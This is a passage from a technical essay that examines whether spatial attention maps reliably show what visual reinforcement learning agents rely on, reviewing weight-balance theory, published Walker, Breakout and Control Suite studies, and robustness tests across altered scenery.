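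Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −∂L/∂w, so its squared length |w|² changes at the rate −2 w·∂L/∂w. In the same way, |v|² changes at the rate −2 v·∂L/∂v. The line above shows that these rates are equal, and therefore

|w|² − |v|² stays constant throughout training.

If all weights start small, this difference starts small and stays small, so each unit's incoming and outgoing weights end up with nearly the same length. In the example, the enlarged robot channel has an incoming strength of 10 and an outgoing strength of 0.1, so the difference between their squares is 99.99. Gradient flow could not produce this difference from small weights. Of the three networks in the table, only the original is balanced. Under the same conditions, the law also rules out a strong channel that later layers don't use, because if a channel's outgoing weights stay near zero, its filter stays about as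 small as it was at the start.

Du and colleagues checked the effect on a network with three layers of weights, whose expected squared lengths started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps of ordinary gradient descent, the squared lengths had grown to 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The gap between the first two layers was still close to its original 9, but it had become small relative to their squared lengths.

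An earlier proof of the law for convolutional networks covered only whole layers, so a single channel's incoming and outgoing strengths could still diverge. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) proved the law for each channel in a pair of convolutional layers with a ReLU between them. This gives the assumption behind the maps some theoretical support. In a balanced network, a channel can't activate strongly merely because its scale happened to be large, and a channel with four times the combined strength (incoming times outgoing) will have a filter twice as strong.

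Even perfect balance doesn't make brightness equal to importance, however. Suppose a filter of strength m sees a pattern with contrast s, so that its activation is m·s, and the next layer reads it with weight m. Its contribution to the next layer is then q = m²·s, and solving for the activation gives

activation = √(q · s)

A region's brightness on the map therefore depends on both its contribution and its contrast. If the floor has four times the contrast of the robot's leg and both contribute equally, the floor looks twice as bright. This could matter in Walker Walk, where the floor is a high-contrast checkerboard.

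Balance also constrains only the total strength of the weights applied to a channel, whereas the claim is about regions. In the Walker Walk encoder, 61,250 weights are applied to each channel of the last convolutional layer, 50 for each of its 1,225 positions. These weights can be large in the middle of the picture and zero at the edges while their total strength still matches the filter's exactly. A bright cell at the edge would then have no influence.

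### Where the balance result stops applying

Real training takes steps of finite size, often adds weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) and estimates gradients from random batches of data. Kunin and colleagues derived how the difference between the squared lengths then develops. With learning rate η and weight decay λ,

difference(t) = e^(−2λt) · difference(0) + η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−τ)) · (|g_in|² − |g_out|²) dτ

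where g_in and g_out are the gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights. Weight decay makes the initial difference fade, while the finite steps add a second term that can have either sign. When the researchers trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the formula matched the measured differences almost perfectly, and with strong weight decay the differences shrank to zero.

Other departures from the ideal also seem fairly harmless. Marcotte and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 50 steps and found that the conserved quantity drifted only slightly, in proportion to the square of the learning rate. According to *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), noise from random batches drives weights towards balance.

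Large steps can have a similar effect, but it may be incomplete. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies the simplest case, two weights u and v whose product should equal a target y. When the learning rate is large enough to make training oscillate, the oscillations pull the weights towards balance, but this pull stops once the oscillations end. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a target of 1, the paper's formula allows training to end with u at 1.93 and v at 0.52, nearly a fourfold difference.

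The choice of optimiser is a more serious problem. The proof requires each weight to move in proportion to its gradient, but Adam, a very common optimiser, adjusts the step for each weight separately. Du and colleagues left such methods to future work. Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified Adam in which every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction. Their numerical search in two-layer linear networks found no conserved quantity, except when each layer had just one weight.

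Stooke and colleagues trained all their agents with Adam, in the Control Suite, Atari games and 3D mazes. The balance theorem therefore doesn't cover the agents whose maps they published. It can't rule out wildly uneven scales in those agents, though Adam may not produce them. Anyone with the trained weights can check by comparing each channel's incoming and outgoing lengths.

Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's average over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. As Kunin and colleagues point out, multiplying the filter by a constant therefore has no effect on the result, so the filter's size does not affect how bright the channel looks. This helps the maps by putting all channels on a similar scale. But the usual version then multiplies each channel by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Multiplying these two numbers by c and dividing the reading weights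 by c changes the channel's brightness but again leaves the output unchanged. The residual classifiers in the CIFAR-10 table all use batch normalisation.

Some training methods rescale a network's weights on purpose. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) describes "teleportation" methods, which follow an ordinary training step with a correction that changes the weights but not the network's function. A map made just before the correction could differ from one made just after it, though the network's output for every image would be the same.

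### Complications in agents

In a classifier, the same loss trains the filters and the layers that use their output. In the agents of Yarats and colleagues and of Grigsby and Qi, the critic and the policy share the filters, but only the critic's gradients train them.

The reply from balanced weights is even weaker for an agent whose policy loss doesn't change the encoder's filters. In that case, the conservation law links each filter to the weights the critic applies to that filter's output, but not to the policy's weights. Even under ideal gradient flow, a channel could be strong because the critic depends on it, while the policy gives it almost no weight.

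The critic and the policy can also depend on different information. A clock on the screen helps the critic estimate how much reward remains, but it may be irrelevant to choosing between left and right. If the two share an encoder, a bright clock in the map would then reflect what the critic uses. Conversely, the policy may depend heavily on a detail that the encoder's filters respond to only weakly because it makes little difference to the expected reward.

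Some encoders learn without reward. Stooke and colleagues trained encoders to match frames from nearby moments, blocked all gradients from the policy, and still got maps that were bright near the ball or an enemy. In such an agent, the filters can't have learned to respond strongly to a region because it helps in choosing actions, since no signal about actions or reward reached them. The policy may well use the ball, but the map would be bright there even if it didn't.

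Finally, an agent's decision can depend on something that isn't in the picture. Suppose a robot walks forward unless it sees an obstacle, and one channel responds to obstacles:

forward speed = 1 − A_obstacle

When the path is empty, the channel's activation is 0 and the robot moves at full speed. That decision depends on the path being empty, because an obstacle there would stop the robot. Yet the channel adds nothing to the map, so the path may be the darkest part of the picture. The same problem arises when an agent searches a maze because no enemy is in view. A dark region in one frame is therefore poor evidence that the agent ignores what happens there.

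### Heat maps made misleading on purpose

So far, the argument has been about what could happen by accident. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, tried to make it happen. They took three ImageNet classifiers and continued training them with an added penalty:

loss = classification loss + λ × penalty on the heat map

In one version, the penalty grew with the distance between the network's heat map and a fixed target map that highlighted only the image's border. For Grad-CAM, a method that combines activations with gradients of the class score, the manipulation counted as successful on 89%, 97% and 82% of 10,000 test images for the three networks. Their accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.5%, from 76.1% to 74.2% and from 74.4% to 73.7%.

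A more ambitious version was meant to swap the heat maps for two objects, so that the one for "African elephant" would highlight a fire engine in the same picture. With another heat-map method, layer-wise relevance propagation, the swap worked on about 95% of 200 test pictures for one of the networks but failed almost completely for another. How easily a network can be altered to produce misleading heat maps seems to depend on its design.

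If the extra training had changed what the networks relied on, the new heat maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues tested this for one manipulated network by disturbing parts of the images step by step and recording how fast the class score fell. When they started with the regions ranked highest in the original network's heat map, the scores of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically. When they followed the manipulated network's own heat map, the scores fell more slowly than when they disturbed regions in random order. The manipulated network apparently still relied on much the same regions as before, even though its heat map highlighted others.

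They altered maps based on gradients or relevance scores, not plain activation maps. One can alter a spatial attention map by rescaling channels, which needs no training and doesn't reduce accuracy. If an encoder has a channel that responds mainly to the robot, one can multiply it by 1,000 and divide its reading weights by 1,000. The map will then show little except the robot, while the agent acts exactly as before. If the encoder has no such channel, one can retrain an unused channel's filter to respond to the robot and set that channel's reading weights to zero.

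Deliberate manipulation shows that a heat map can fail to reflect a network's behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Such manipulation matters most when someone has an interest in the result. Heo and colleagues give the example of a program that relies on race and sex to predict people's income. Its developer could retrain it to hide these features from the heat map, then submit it to a regulator. With a spatial attention map, an inspector who has the weights could undo simple rescaling by dividing each channel by its typical activation over many images. This would not expose a channel that responds strongly but has reading weights of zero. To find such a channel, the inspector would have to examine how the rest of the network uses it.

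## What have these maps shown in trained agents?

Researchers usually publish spatial attention maps of agents to help explain why one training method earned higher returns than another. What a map can show depends largely on which encoders they compare and on what the image contains besides the robot or the ball.

### The walker's knee and the cheetah's stars

Laskin and colleagues made maps from the last convolutional layer for Walker Walk and for Cheetah Run, in which a simulated cheetah has to run forwards. They compared an agent trained on unaltered images with agents trained with augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, for example by cropping them or converting them to grey. They tested combinations of augmentations on Walker Walk because an agent trained without augmentation fails there, with returns well below 200.

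They describe the walker's maps differently in the text and in the figure caption. In the text, they report that the unaugmented agent's activation is concentrated at the forward knee, while random cropping or translation makes the edges of the whole body stand out, which they call a more complete and robust representation of the robot's state. In the caption, they credit cropping with making the agent focus on the body and ignore irrelevant details, compared with the unaugmented agent.

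The knee doesn't fit the caption, because it is part of the robot. The failing agent therefore also had its strongest response on the robot, though over a smaller area than the successful agent. Judging by the text, cropping mainly changed how much of the body was highlighted. Checking only whether the brightest spot was on the robot would not have ruled out the failing agent, which had a return of 42.

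The explanation in the text is plausible, because the position of one knee doesn't determine most of what the reward depends on. The returns also support it. An agent that read joint positions and velocities directly from the simulator had a return of 948, and the crop-trained agent reached 918 from images alone, so its encoder seems to pass on most of the information the task requires. But this evidence does not depend on the map.

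The narrow map may also be a result of the agent's failure rather than its cause. An agent's encoder learns from frames that the agent collects itself, and a walker that never learns to walk collects few frames of an upright stride. The unaugmented agent's return was 127 after 100,000 simulator steps and 42 after 500,000. Maps from several points in training would help show whether the response narrowed to the knee before the return fell.

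The claim about irrelevant details has better support in Cheetah Run. The encoder trained without augmentation responds to the stars in the background as well as to the cheetah, which Laskin and colleagues think likely harms performance. The agent trained without augmentation had a return of 197 after 500,000 steps, compared with 728 for their method. However, the agent that scored 728 was trained with random translation, while the map praised in the caption came from random cropping.

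The stars may not have done any harm. A star that stays in the same place in every frame adds a constant, which the next layer can offset. With random cropping, the same star shifts by up to 16 pixels between training examples, and these shifts are unrelated to reward, so training may weaken the response to it. The stars could then fade from the map even if they never hurt the unaugmented agent's performance. Painting over them and retraining that agent would test this.

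Laskin and colleagues also suggest that cropping improves "contingency-awareness", the ability to recognise what the agent controls. In these scenes, almost everything that moves does so because the robot moves, so an encoder that responds to any motion, or just to strong edges, could produce the same map. Telling these explanations apart would require a scene with a second moving robot that the agent doesn't control.

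### Paddle, ball and bricks

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Stooke and colleagues compared four encoders on a single scene from the game:

| Encoder | Training | Where the map is bright |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None (random weights) | Mostly the bricks |
| Weak, without reward | Matching frames from nearby moments | The paddle |
| Strong, without reward | The same, with random image shifts and sequences of frames | Near the ball |
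| Trained with reward | Together with the policy | Near the ball |

"Weak" and "strong" refer to how well agents played when they learned a policy on top of the encoder. The strong encoder's training differed from the weak one's in two ways, so the maps can't show which difference moved the highlight to the ball.

The way these encoders learn suggests an explanation, however. For each frame, training asks the encoder to pick out the frame a few steps later from a batch of candidates. With l_ij as the score for matching frame i to candidate j, and candidate i as the right answer, the loss is

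loss = −log( exp(l_ii) / Σ_j exp(l_ij) )

For Atari games, Stooke and colleagues build each batch of 512 candidates from 32 stretches of 16 consecutive steps. Pure guessing gives a loss of log 512, or about 6.24. If the candidates came from unrelated moments, the position of the paddle might be enough to rule out most of them. With consecutive steps, an encoder that recognises only the right stretch must still guess among 16 frames, which gives a loss of about 2.77. To do better, it has to respond to something that changes from one step to the next, such as the ball, which moves almost all the time.

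This training should therefore produce roughly the highlight seen near the ball, whether or not a policy needs it. This explanation is incomplete, because the paddle moves too, and using sequences made no difference in the other Atari games that Stooke and colleagues tested. A highlight near the ball also doesn't guarantee good play. When they trained an encoder without reward alongside the agent, instead of in advance on recorded games, the agent performed worse in Breakout than with ordinary reward-based training.

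### What the untrained encoder adds

The untrained encoder serves as a control. Its weights are random, so its highlights can come only from the image and the network's design. It may highlight the bricks because they form a wide band with many edges. If a trained encoder's map were also bright on the bricks, this would be weak evidence that training had made them important. The highlight near the ball is more informative because it is absent from the untrained map, so it probably comes from training.

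An untrained encoder's map depends on its random weights, so another untrained encoder might highlight the paddle or the edge of the screen instead. Testing several would show how much the map varies by chance. The control also can't show whether the policy uses the ball, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The walker maps would benefit from the same control. A robot's outline is a strong edge, so random filters might respond along the whole body without any training. If they did, the bright outline in the crop-trained agent's map would not be evidence that cropping had taught the encoder to find the body. The narrow response at the knee, produced by training without augmentation, would then be the more unusual result and the one to explain.

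### The game score

Stooke and colleagues show more maps in an appendix. In one Breakout example, the map for the encoder trained with reward is bright on the displayed game score, while the map for the encoder trained without reward is bright on the paddle and ball. They conclude that reward-trained encoders also attend to potentially distracting features such as the score. In the main figure, though, the reward-trained encoder's map is bright near the ball. Both maps can be correct, since an encoder's response can vary between scenes, but each map alone would give a very different impression of the agent.

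The other appendix maps don't follow this pattern. They come from Lasertag, a 3D game in which the agent hunts and tags opponents. In these maps, the encoder that highlights the score was trained on Pixel Control, an extra task that involves predicting changes on the screen. The displayed score changes whenever the agent earns points, so it is unsurprising that this encoder responds to it. The reward-trained encoder instead highlights a coin in one scene and an enemy in another, much like the encoder trained by matching frames. The general statement about reward-trained encoders is therefore based on the Breakout maps.

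Stooke and colleagues also judge attention to the paddle differently in the two Breakout figures. In the main figure, a response to the paddle distinguishes the weak encoder, which they say relies heavily on the paddle to tell frames apart. In the appendix, they describe the successful encoder as focusing "properly on the paddle and ball". The paddle is relevant because a player has to locate it to return the ball. If the map shows a fault in the weak encoder, it is the missing response to the ball.

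The game score, like an on-screen clock, may be useful to the critic. To test whether an agent's play depends on the score, researchers have to change the displayed score during a game, as they have done in Amidar, another Atari game.

### Natural videos behind the robot

Fan and Li (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, replaced the Control Suite's plain background with natural videos. The training videos showed people arranging flowers. The test videos were of many other kinds, and several could play one after another in the same episode.

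Fan and Li's maps of the trained encoder, made on the test videos, are bright along the edges of the robot's body and dark over most of the background. The maps include consecutive frames from several tasks. They are better evidence about distractors than the walker maps, because the background moves, varies and is new to the encoder. Fan and Li conclude that their method, DRIBO, trains agents to focus on the body and ignore irrelevant details. They also say the maps show a "more complete and robust representation", the same words that Laskin and colleagues used for the walker.

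DRIBO makes two randomly altered versions of each sequence of images and trains the encoder to represent them alike. In outline, its loss at each step is

loss = −(information shared by the two representations) + β × (difference between them)

The first term rewards the encoder for keeping what the versions have in common. The second, weighted by the constant β, penalises it for keeping anything found in only one of them. In their theory, Fan and Li treat whatever the two versions don't share as irrelevant to the task.

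This theory doesn't guarantee that the encoder will ignore a background video. The two versions are random crops, 84 pixels wide, of the same 100-pixel frame. On average, they overlap by about 87% of their area, so most of the background appears in both and counts as shared. Fan and Li found that removing the second term made little difference on plain backgrounds but substantially lowered returns with videos. The term evidently helps, though the theory doesn't fully explain why. The dark backgrounds in the maps are informative because the loss alone doesn't imply them.

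### Does the background fade layer by layer?

Fan and Li also show a map for each convolutional layer and conclude that the encoder gradually filters out the background. This would make sense if early layers respond to any local contrast and later layers respond to combinations typical of a robot's limbs.

However, the same fading can appear when the encoder filters nothing out. Suppose the mean activation in one layer is 0.5 on the body, 0.25 on the video and 0 in an empty corner. After a softmax and the usual rescaling to a colour scale from 0 to 1, the video has a value of 0.44. If a later layer has mean activations of 4, 2 and 0, its response to the video is still half its response to the body, but the video's value drops to 0.12. Any comparison between layers that uses a softmax has this problem. Plotting the ratio of background to body activation for each layer would avoid it.

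A falling ratio also would not mean that the information is gone, since large weights in later layers can make up for weak activations. To test whether the information is lost, one could train a small network to identify the video from each layer's activations and check whether its accuracy falls with depth.

### The missing comparison

Fan and Li show maps only for DRIBO's encoder, not for the agents of Laskin and colleagues, which earned high returns with the training videos but much lower ones with the test videos. Maps of those agents with both sets of videos would have been especially useful. If the body were bright in both cases, a focused map would not be enough to explain DRIBO's advantage. If the background were bright only with the test videos, the maps would support Fan and Li's explanation.

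Fan and Li use t-SNE plots, rather than attention maps, to compare DRIBO with CURL, a method that trains an encoder to recognise two crops of the same observation. The t-SNE technique shows each representation as a point on a plane, with similar ones close together where possible. Observations with similar robot postures but different background videos lie near each other in DRIBO's plot and far apart in CURL's.

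This comparison is more direct evidence on the question than the maps, because it changes the background and includes a competing method. It also uses the representation that the policy takes as input, which comes from a later stage of the network. But distances in a t-SNE plot are only a rough guide, and the policy might not depend on the numbers that separate CURL's points.

### Memory beyond the map

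DRIBO's encoder doesn't end with its convolutional layers. It also has a recurrent part, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. At each step t,

h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1))

z_t is drawn from p(z_t | h_t, o_t)

Here o_t is the current image, a_(t−1) is the previous action, h_t is a memory of 200 numbers and z_t is a list of 30 numbers that combines this memory with the image. The policy and the critic take all 230 numbers as input. These numbers don't correspond to positions in the image, so the spatial attention map can only cover earlier stages.

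This limits what the maps can show about what the agent relies on. DRIBO receives one frame at a time, so any information about the walker's speed has to come from the recurrent part. The recurrent part could also build up a faint response to the video over many steps, or remove a strong one. The Lasertag agents have a similar memory after their convolutional layers, so their maps have the same limit.

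### When a dark background is a fault

Fan and Li also tested DRIBO on Procgen, a set of games with varied levels, where it had the best average score of the methods they compared. It did badly in a few games. In DodgeBall, its mean score on new levels was 3.8, compared with 11.7 for PPO, a standard learning algorithm without augmentation. Fan and Li explain that touching a wall ends the game, but the walls stay still throughout a level. A map that is dark on everything except moving objects therefore isn't always desirable.

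Fan and Li suspect that DRIBO fails to capture the walls because it is trained to tell apart observations from different moments of the same game, and a wall that never moves doesn't help with that. They give a similar explanation for Plunder, where a label in the corner shows which ships to attack and stays the same throughout a game. Maps from these games could have tested whether the encoder responds weakly to the walls and the label, but they show none.

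A dark background is therefore a good sign only if one already knows that the background is irrelevant. Researchers know this in the Control Suite with added videos because they added the videos themselves as distractors. In a game, someone has to decide which parts of the screen matter, and they can easily mistake walls for scenery.

### Later papers

More recent work on robustness doesn't always use such maps. In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) measured how much an agent's actions varied when they altered its observations. They also reported t-SNE plots and returns in altered scenes. They compared their method, SADA, with an older one, SVEA. Both train the critic on altered images, but only SADA also trains the policy on them. SVEA's actions varied much more when the image was rotated or shifted than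 when its colours changed or another image was laid over it.

A spatial attention map could easily fail to show this weakness. When the robot moves to another part of the picture, a convolutional layer's response moves with it, so the map stays bright on the robot. But the next layer has separate weights for each position, so its output may change considerably. In Walker Walk with large shifts, SVEA's return was only 58, though its map might still have been centred on the robot in every frame.

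Almuzairee and colleagues also point out that the critic may become robust in place of the encoder. If the layers after the encoder learn to cancel the effect of an altered background, the critic's estimates stay accurate even though the encoder still responds to the change. A bright background in a map would then be weak evidence about the critic's robustness. The policy may remain sensitive to the background, because it has its own later layers and SVEA doesn't train these on altered images.

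Researchers still use activation maps, as in the 2026 papers on FOCUS and focus pooling. They calculate the maps in much the same way as in 2020, but some now make more modest claims about what a map shows, as Grigorov and colleagues do, or run more tests alongside it, as Beylier and colleagues do. These papers are too few to establish a general change in practice.

### Few frames, judged by eye

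The maps of Laskin, Stooke, Fan and their colleagues cover very few of the images an agent sees. One episode of Walker Walk contains 500 observations when the agent repeats each action for two steps, but the main Breakout comparison uses a single scene. The returns for Walker Walk are averages over ten training runs, while a map shows one encoder at one moment, so another run with the same return might have a different map.

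One scene is weak evidence. If each of the four Breakout encoders highlighted the bricks, the paddle or the ball at random, the two strong encoders would agree on one object, and the other two would both miss it, about 15% of the time. The pattern in the figure is suggestive, but the same pattern across a few dozen scenes would be much more convincing.

In all three studies, the researchers also judged the maps by eye and did not measure what share of the activation fell on the robot, the ball or the background. Judgements made this way can shift, as they did with the paddle. Small differences are also hard to assess by eye, especially when a softmax and separate colour scales can exaggerate them.

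When the researchers interpreted the maps, they already knew which agents performed well. A highlight on the knee looks too narrow once one knows that the walker falls over, but if the same agent had walked well, the highlight could have been taken as a sign that it had found the most important joint. None of the three studies used maps to predict, before seeing the returns, which of several agents would do better.

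## Does an agent with a focused map ignore the scenery?

Laskin and colleagues found that the attention map was bright on the walker's body, and took this as a sign that random cropping makes the agent ignore irrelevant details. If they are right, an agent trained with random crops should keep walking when the floor or the background looks different. They did not report testing this on Walker Walk, but other researchers soon tested it on very similar agents.

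### The same walk in new scenery

Grigsby and Qi built DeepMind Control Remastered, a version of the Control Suite in which a number called the visual seed determines the look of the scene. It has more than 300 floors, such as rock, grass, sand and ice, and more than 100 backgrounds. The camera and lights move only a little, so that the important parts of the scene stay visible. Researchers can also vary one part of the scene while the rest keeps its usual look.

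The three agents trained only in the standard scene. One trained with random crops, and another with random crops and colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the training images. The third used no crops, but its encoder also learned to reconstruct the image. Grigsby and Qi then tested them for 300 episodes per kind of change, spread over 100 visual seeds. The table gives the mean returns in Walker Walk over five training runs.

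| What changed | Crop | Crop and colour jitter | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 919 | 925 | 644 |
| Lighting | 830 | 905 | 538 |
| Camera | 518 | 460 | 146 |
| Robot's colour | 551 | 853 | 317 |
| Background | 106 | 240 | 54 |
| Floor | 31 | 535 | 32 |
| Everything | 28 | 72 | 25 |

The crop agent lost most of its return when either the floor or the background changed. If it had ignored the scenery, its return would have stayed close to 919. Its return also fell to 551 when only the robot's colour changed, so an agent can fail even when only the object it is supposed to focus on changes.

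Cropping did help with camera movements. The crop agent kept 56% of its return, compared with 23% for the reconstruction agent. A crop shifts the whole picture much as a small camera movement does, but it never changes a texture. Colour jitter helped most with new floors and robot colours. The agents seem to have become robust mainly to changes that resemble those in their training images.

To test whether the new scenes are harder to read, Grigsby and Qi trained agents from scratch in three altered versions of Walker Walk. The agents mostly did about as well as in the standard scene, although the crop agent collapsed early in training in one version. The altered images therefore usually contain enough information for walking, and the very low returns come from moving an agent out of the scene it trained in.

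### How close are these agents to the one in the published map?

Grigsby and Qi's crop agent closely resembles the agent whose map Laskin and colleagues published. Both agents have the same number of convolutional layers and filters, take the same number of frames as input, and trained for the same number of simulator steps. Their returns in the standard scene are almost equal.

The cropping differs, however. Grigsby and Qi add a 4-pixel border around an 84-pixel frame, fill it by repeating the colours at the edge and cut out a random patch of the original size. The picture can therefore shift over a range of 8 pixels, instead of the original method's 16. They also mix some uncropped images into training and add a small penalty when the encoder's output differs between cropped and uncropped versions of an image. If the penalty has any effect, it should make the encoder more stable, but the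 smaller shifts could matter.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) tested the original kind of crop, which it called RAD after Laskin and colleagues' method. It introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents train in the standard scene and are then tested in four kinds of altered scene. Two randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the robot, one mildly and one strongly. The other two add natural videos, which replace only the sky in "video easy" and everything behind the robot, including the floor, in "video hard".

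RAD's mean return in Walker Walk was 636 with mild colour changes, 400 with strong ones, 606 with easy videos and 56 with hard videos. Unlike the agent in the published map, these agents have an encoder with 11 convolutional layers and hold each action for four simulator steps instead of two. Hansen and Wang report a 21 by 21 grid, which 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 2 in the first layer only would produce. With those settings, each cell of the last layer covers 43 by 43 pixels, compared with 15 by 15 in the encoder behind the published map.

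Easy videos and Grigsby and Qi's new backgrounds both leave the floor in place, but the return is 606 with the easy videos and 106 with the new backgrounds. The two studies differ in encoder, crop size, training and background images, so we can't tell which of these explains the gap. Still, neither study supports a claim as general as "random crop makes agents ignore the background."

The hard videos also remove the moving floor tiles, so the drop to 56 could come partly from missing information about speed and partly from the distracting picture.

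### A ball, a cup and a concrete floor

Grigsby and Qi made their spatial attention maps for Ball in Cup, the ball-catching task, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for every simulator step the ball is in the cup. The returns below include a third agent, trained with crops and network randomisation. Network randomisation changes the colours and textures of the training images by passing them through a convolutional layer with random weights.

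| What changed | Crop | Crop and colour jitter | Crop and network randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 935 | 956 | 949 |
| Lighting | 919 | 955 | 948 |
| Camera | 873 | 890 | 865 |
| Body colour | 261 | 928 | 938 |
| Floor | 147 | 949 | 933 |
| Background | 119 | 509 | 582 |
| Everything | 103 | 322 | 411 |

Grigsby and Qi compared the maps of the crop agent and the jitter agent. On the checkerboard floor from training, both maps are bright along the ball's path and at the nearest edge of the cup. On a concrete floor, the crop agent's map spreads to the floor, while the jitter agent's map stays on the ball and cup.

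Someone who saw only the maps from the training scene could therefore have described both agents the same way and been badly wrong about one of them. On new floors, the jitter agent earned 949 and the crop agent 147, not far above the roughly 100 that the weaker agents earned when everything changed.

The maps from the concrete scene differed between the agents in a way consistent with their returns. This is the best evidence so far that spatial attention maps can be informative about robustness, but it is weak, because the comparison uses one altered texture and Grigsby and Qi judged the maps by eye to explain a difference in returns that they had already measured. The colour scale may also contribute to the difference between the maps. If the ball produces a weaker response against concrete than against the checkerboard, rescaling the map will brighten the floor even if the response to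 the floor has not grown. The unscaled activations would show whether it had.

The concrete map also gives little information about how the agent handles other changes. The jitter agent kept nearly all of its return on new floors, but its return fell to 509 with new backgrounds. Discovering this from maps would require making them for new backgrounds too. Once those altered scenes exist, running the agent in them measures robustness directly. A map can add a hint about where in the image the problem starts.

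### One state, hundreds of floors

Grigsby and Qi tested the encoder more directly. They froze the simulation in one state, drew that state with hundreds of different floors and passed all the images through the encoder. Everything relevant to the task was identical in every image, so any difference in the encoder's output had to come from the floor.

Let e_i(k) be the i-th of the encoder's 50 output numbers for floor k, and ē_i its average over all K floors. The spread of that number is its standard deviation:

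σ_i = √( (1/K) Σ_k (e_i(k) − ē_i)² )

An encoder that ignores the floor has a spread, σ_i, of 0 for all 50 numbers. In these agents each number lies between −1 and 1, so no spread can exceed 1. The numbers have no meaningful order, so Grigsby and Qi sorted the spreads from smallest to largest, and they averaged the results over five trained agents. In Ball in Cup, the encoder trained with network randomisation gave much more consistent outputs than the one trained with crops alone. They repeated the test for the jitter agent in another task, Cartpole Balance, and got similar results. The spread test and the maps agree about the crop agent in Ball in Cup, but no other agent was examined with both methods in the same task.

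This test avoids a weakness of the maps. Rescaling a channel and its reading weights can change the map, but it does not change the encoder's output, so the spread stays the same. The test also covers hundreds of floors and gives numbers that other researchers can compare.

A small spread across floors is not enough, because an encoder that produced the same 50 numbers for every image would have zero spread and be useless. The agents here earned returns of about 950, so their encoders clearly distinguish states, but in general one should compare the spread across floors with the spread across different states. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison visually in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. They gave each of ten cartpole states 40 new backgrounds and plotted the encoder's outputs for all 400 images with t-SNE.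 With their own method, T2RD, images of the same state formed tight groups and different states stayed apart, more clearly than with three other methods.

The policy may also give little weight to the outputs that vary most. It is safer to look at the actions themselves, and a result by Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, explains why. They consider policies that choose an action from the current observation alone. Let π(a | o) be the probability that the policy takes action a when it receives observation o, and let P_ξ(o | s) be the probability that scene ξ shows observation o when the true state is s. The agent's behaviour in each state is then

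π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · P_ξ(o | s)

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the agent's return in scene ξ equals the return that π_ξ would earn if it acted on the true states. If the physics and rewards stay fixed, a change of scenery can therefore lower the return only by changing the actions the agent takes in the same states. Almuzairee and colleagues measure how much actions vary between altered and unaltered images, which is closer to measuring this change in actions than the spread of an encoder's output is.

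### Using the background or being disrupted by it

These failures may not show what an agent relied on in training, because an unfamiliar floor may disrupt an agent that never used the old one. The claim by Laskin and colleagues could still be true of the training scene, where the agent might choose its actions from the body alone, even though it falls over on gravel.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one joint receives the command

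command = tanh(2r + 3b − 3)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, r describes the robot's posture and varies between −1 and 1, and b is the encoder's response to the floor. On the training floor b is always 1, so the last two terms cancel and the command is tanh(2r), which runs from −0.96 to 0.96 as the posture changes. The floor contributes no information at all. On a new floor with b = 2, the command becomes tanh(2r + 3), which runs only from 0.76 to 1.00. The joint now pushes hard in one direction whatever the posture, and the robot falls.

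The term 3b does no harm as long as b stays at 1, so training does not push the agent to remove it. Varying the floor during training would make it harmful, which may be partly why colour jitter and network randomisation helped so much.

*KAGE-Bench* shows disruption very clearly. Its agents play a simple platform game, running to the right, and the researchers change one visual feature at a time. The table shows how much of its success rate an agent lost when only the background changed.

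| Background in training | Background in the test | Success lost |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 92% |
| Black | Random noise | 99% |
| Black | 128 images | 93% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 19% |
| One image | Another image | 10% |
| Three images | Another image | None |

A plain black background never changes, so it gives the agent no information about where it is or what to do. The collapse in return on purple must therefore come from disruption rather than lost information. An image has details an agent could learn from, yet replacing one image with another lowered the return by only 10%. The drop in return is evidently a poor guide to how much the agent had been using the background.

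Completion rates from the same game also support this reading. A policy that always runs right and jumps, without looking at the screen, completes the course in 59% of episodes, although it earns far less reward because the game deducts points for jumping. By contrast, an agent trained on black completed the course in at most 8% of episodes on purple. Cherepanov and colleagues count each agent's best result at any point in training, so an agent saved at an arbitrary point might do even worse.

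These results do not settle whether the walker agent ignores the scenery. A checkerboard that slides past at walking speed gives the agent information that a black screen does not, and the crop agent may well have used it. Hansen and Wang report that their baseline agents, including RAD, tend to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward but can be missing from the test scene. They give no separate experiment for this, but it is plausible because a shadow changes with the robot's posture. It can also be hard to decide what counts as irrelevant. Wang and colleagues use the agent's shadow as an example of something irrelevant to control, yet an agent could learn about its legs from it.

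### An experiment that could tell them apart

To tell whether the agent uses the floor or is only disrupted when it looks unfamiliar, researchers need a floor that looks familiar but carries false information. In a simulator, they could keep the checkerboard but slide it under the robot at the wrong speed, choosing speeds that the agent met during training. This would break only the link between the tiles' motion and the robot's true speed. They could then run the opposite test, with a new texture that slides at the correct speed.

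| Familiar floor, wrong speed | New floor, correct speed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Return holds | Return falls | The new texture disrupts the agent, which does not need the floor's motion |
| Return falls | Return holds | The agent uses the floor's motion and copes with new textures |
| Return falls | Return falls | The agent uses the floor's motion, and new textures may disrupt it as well |
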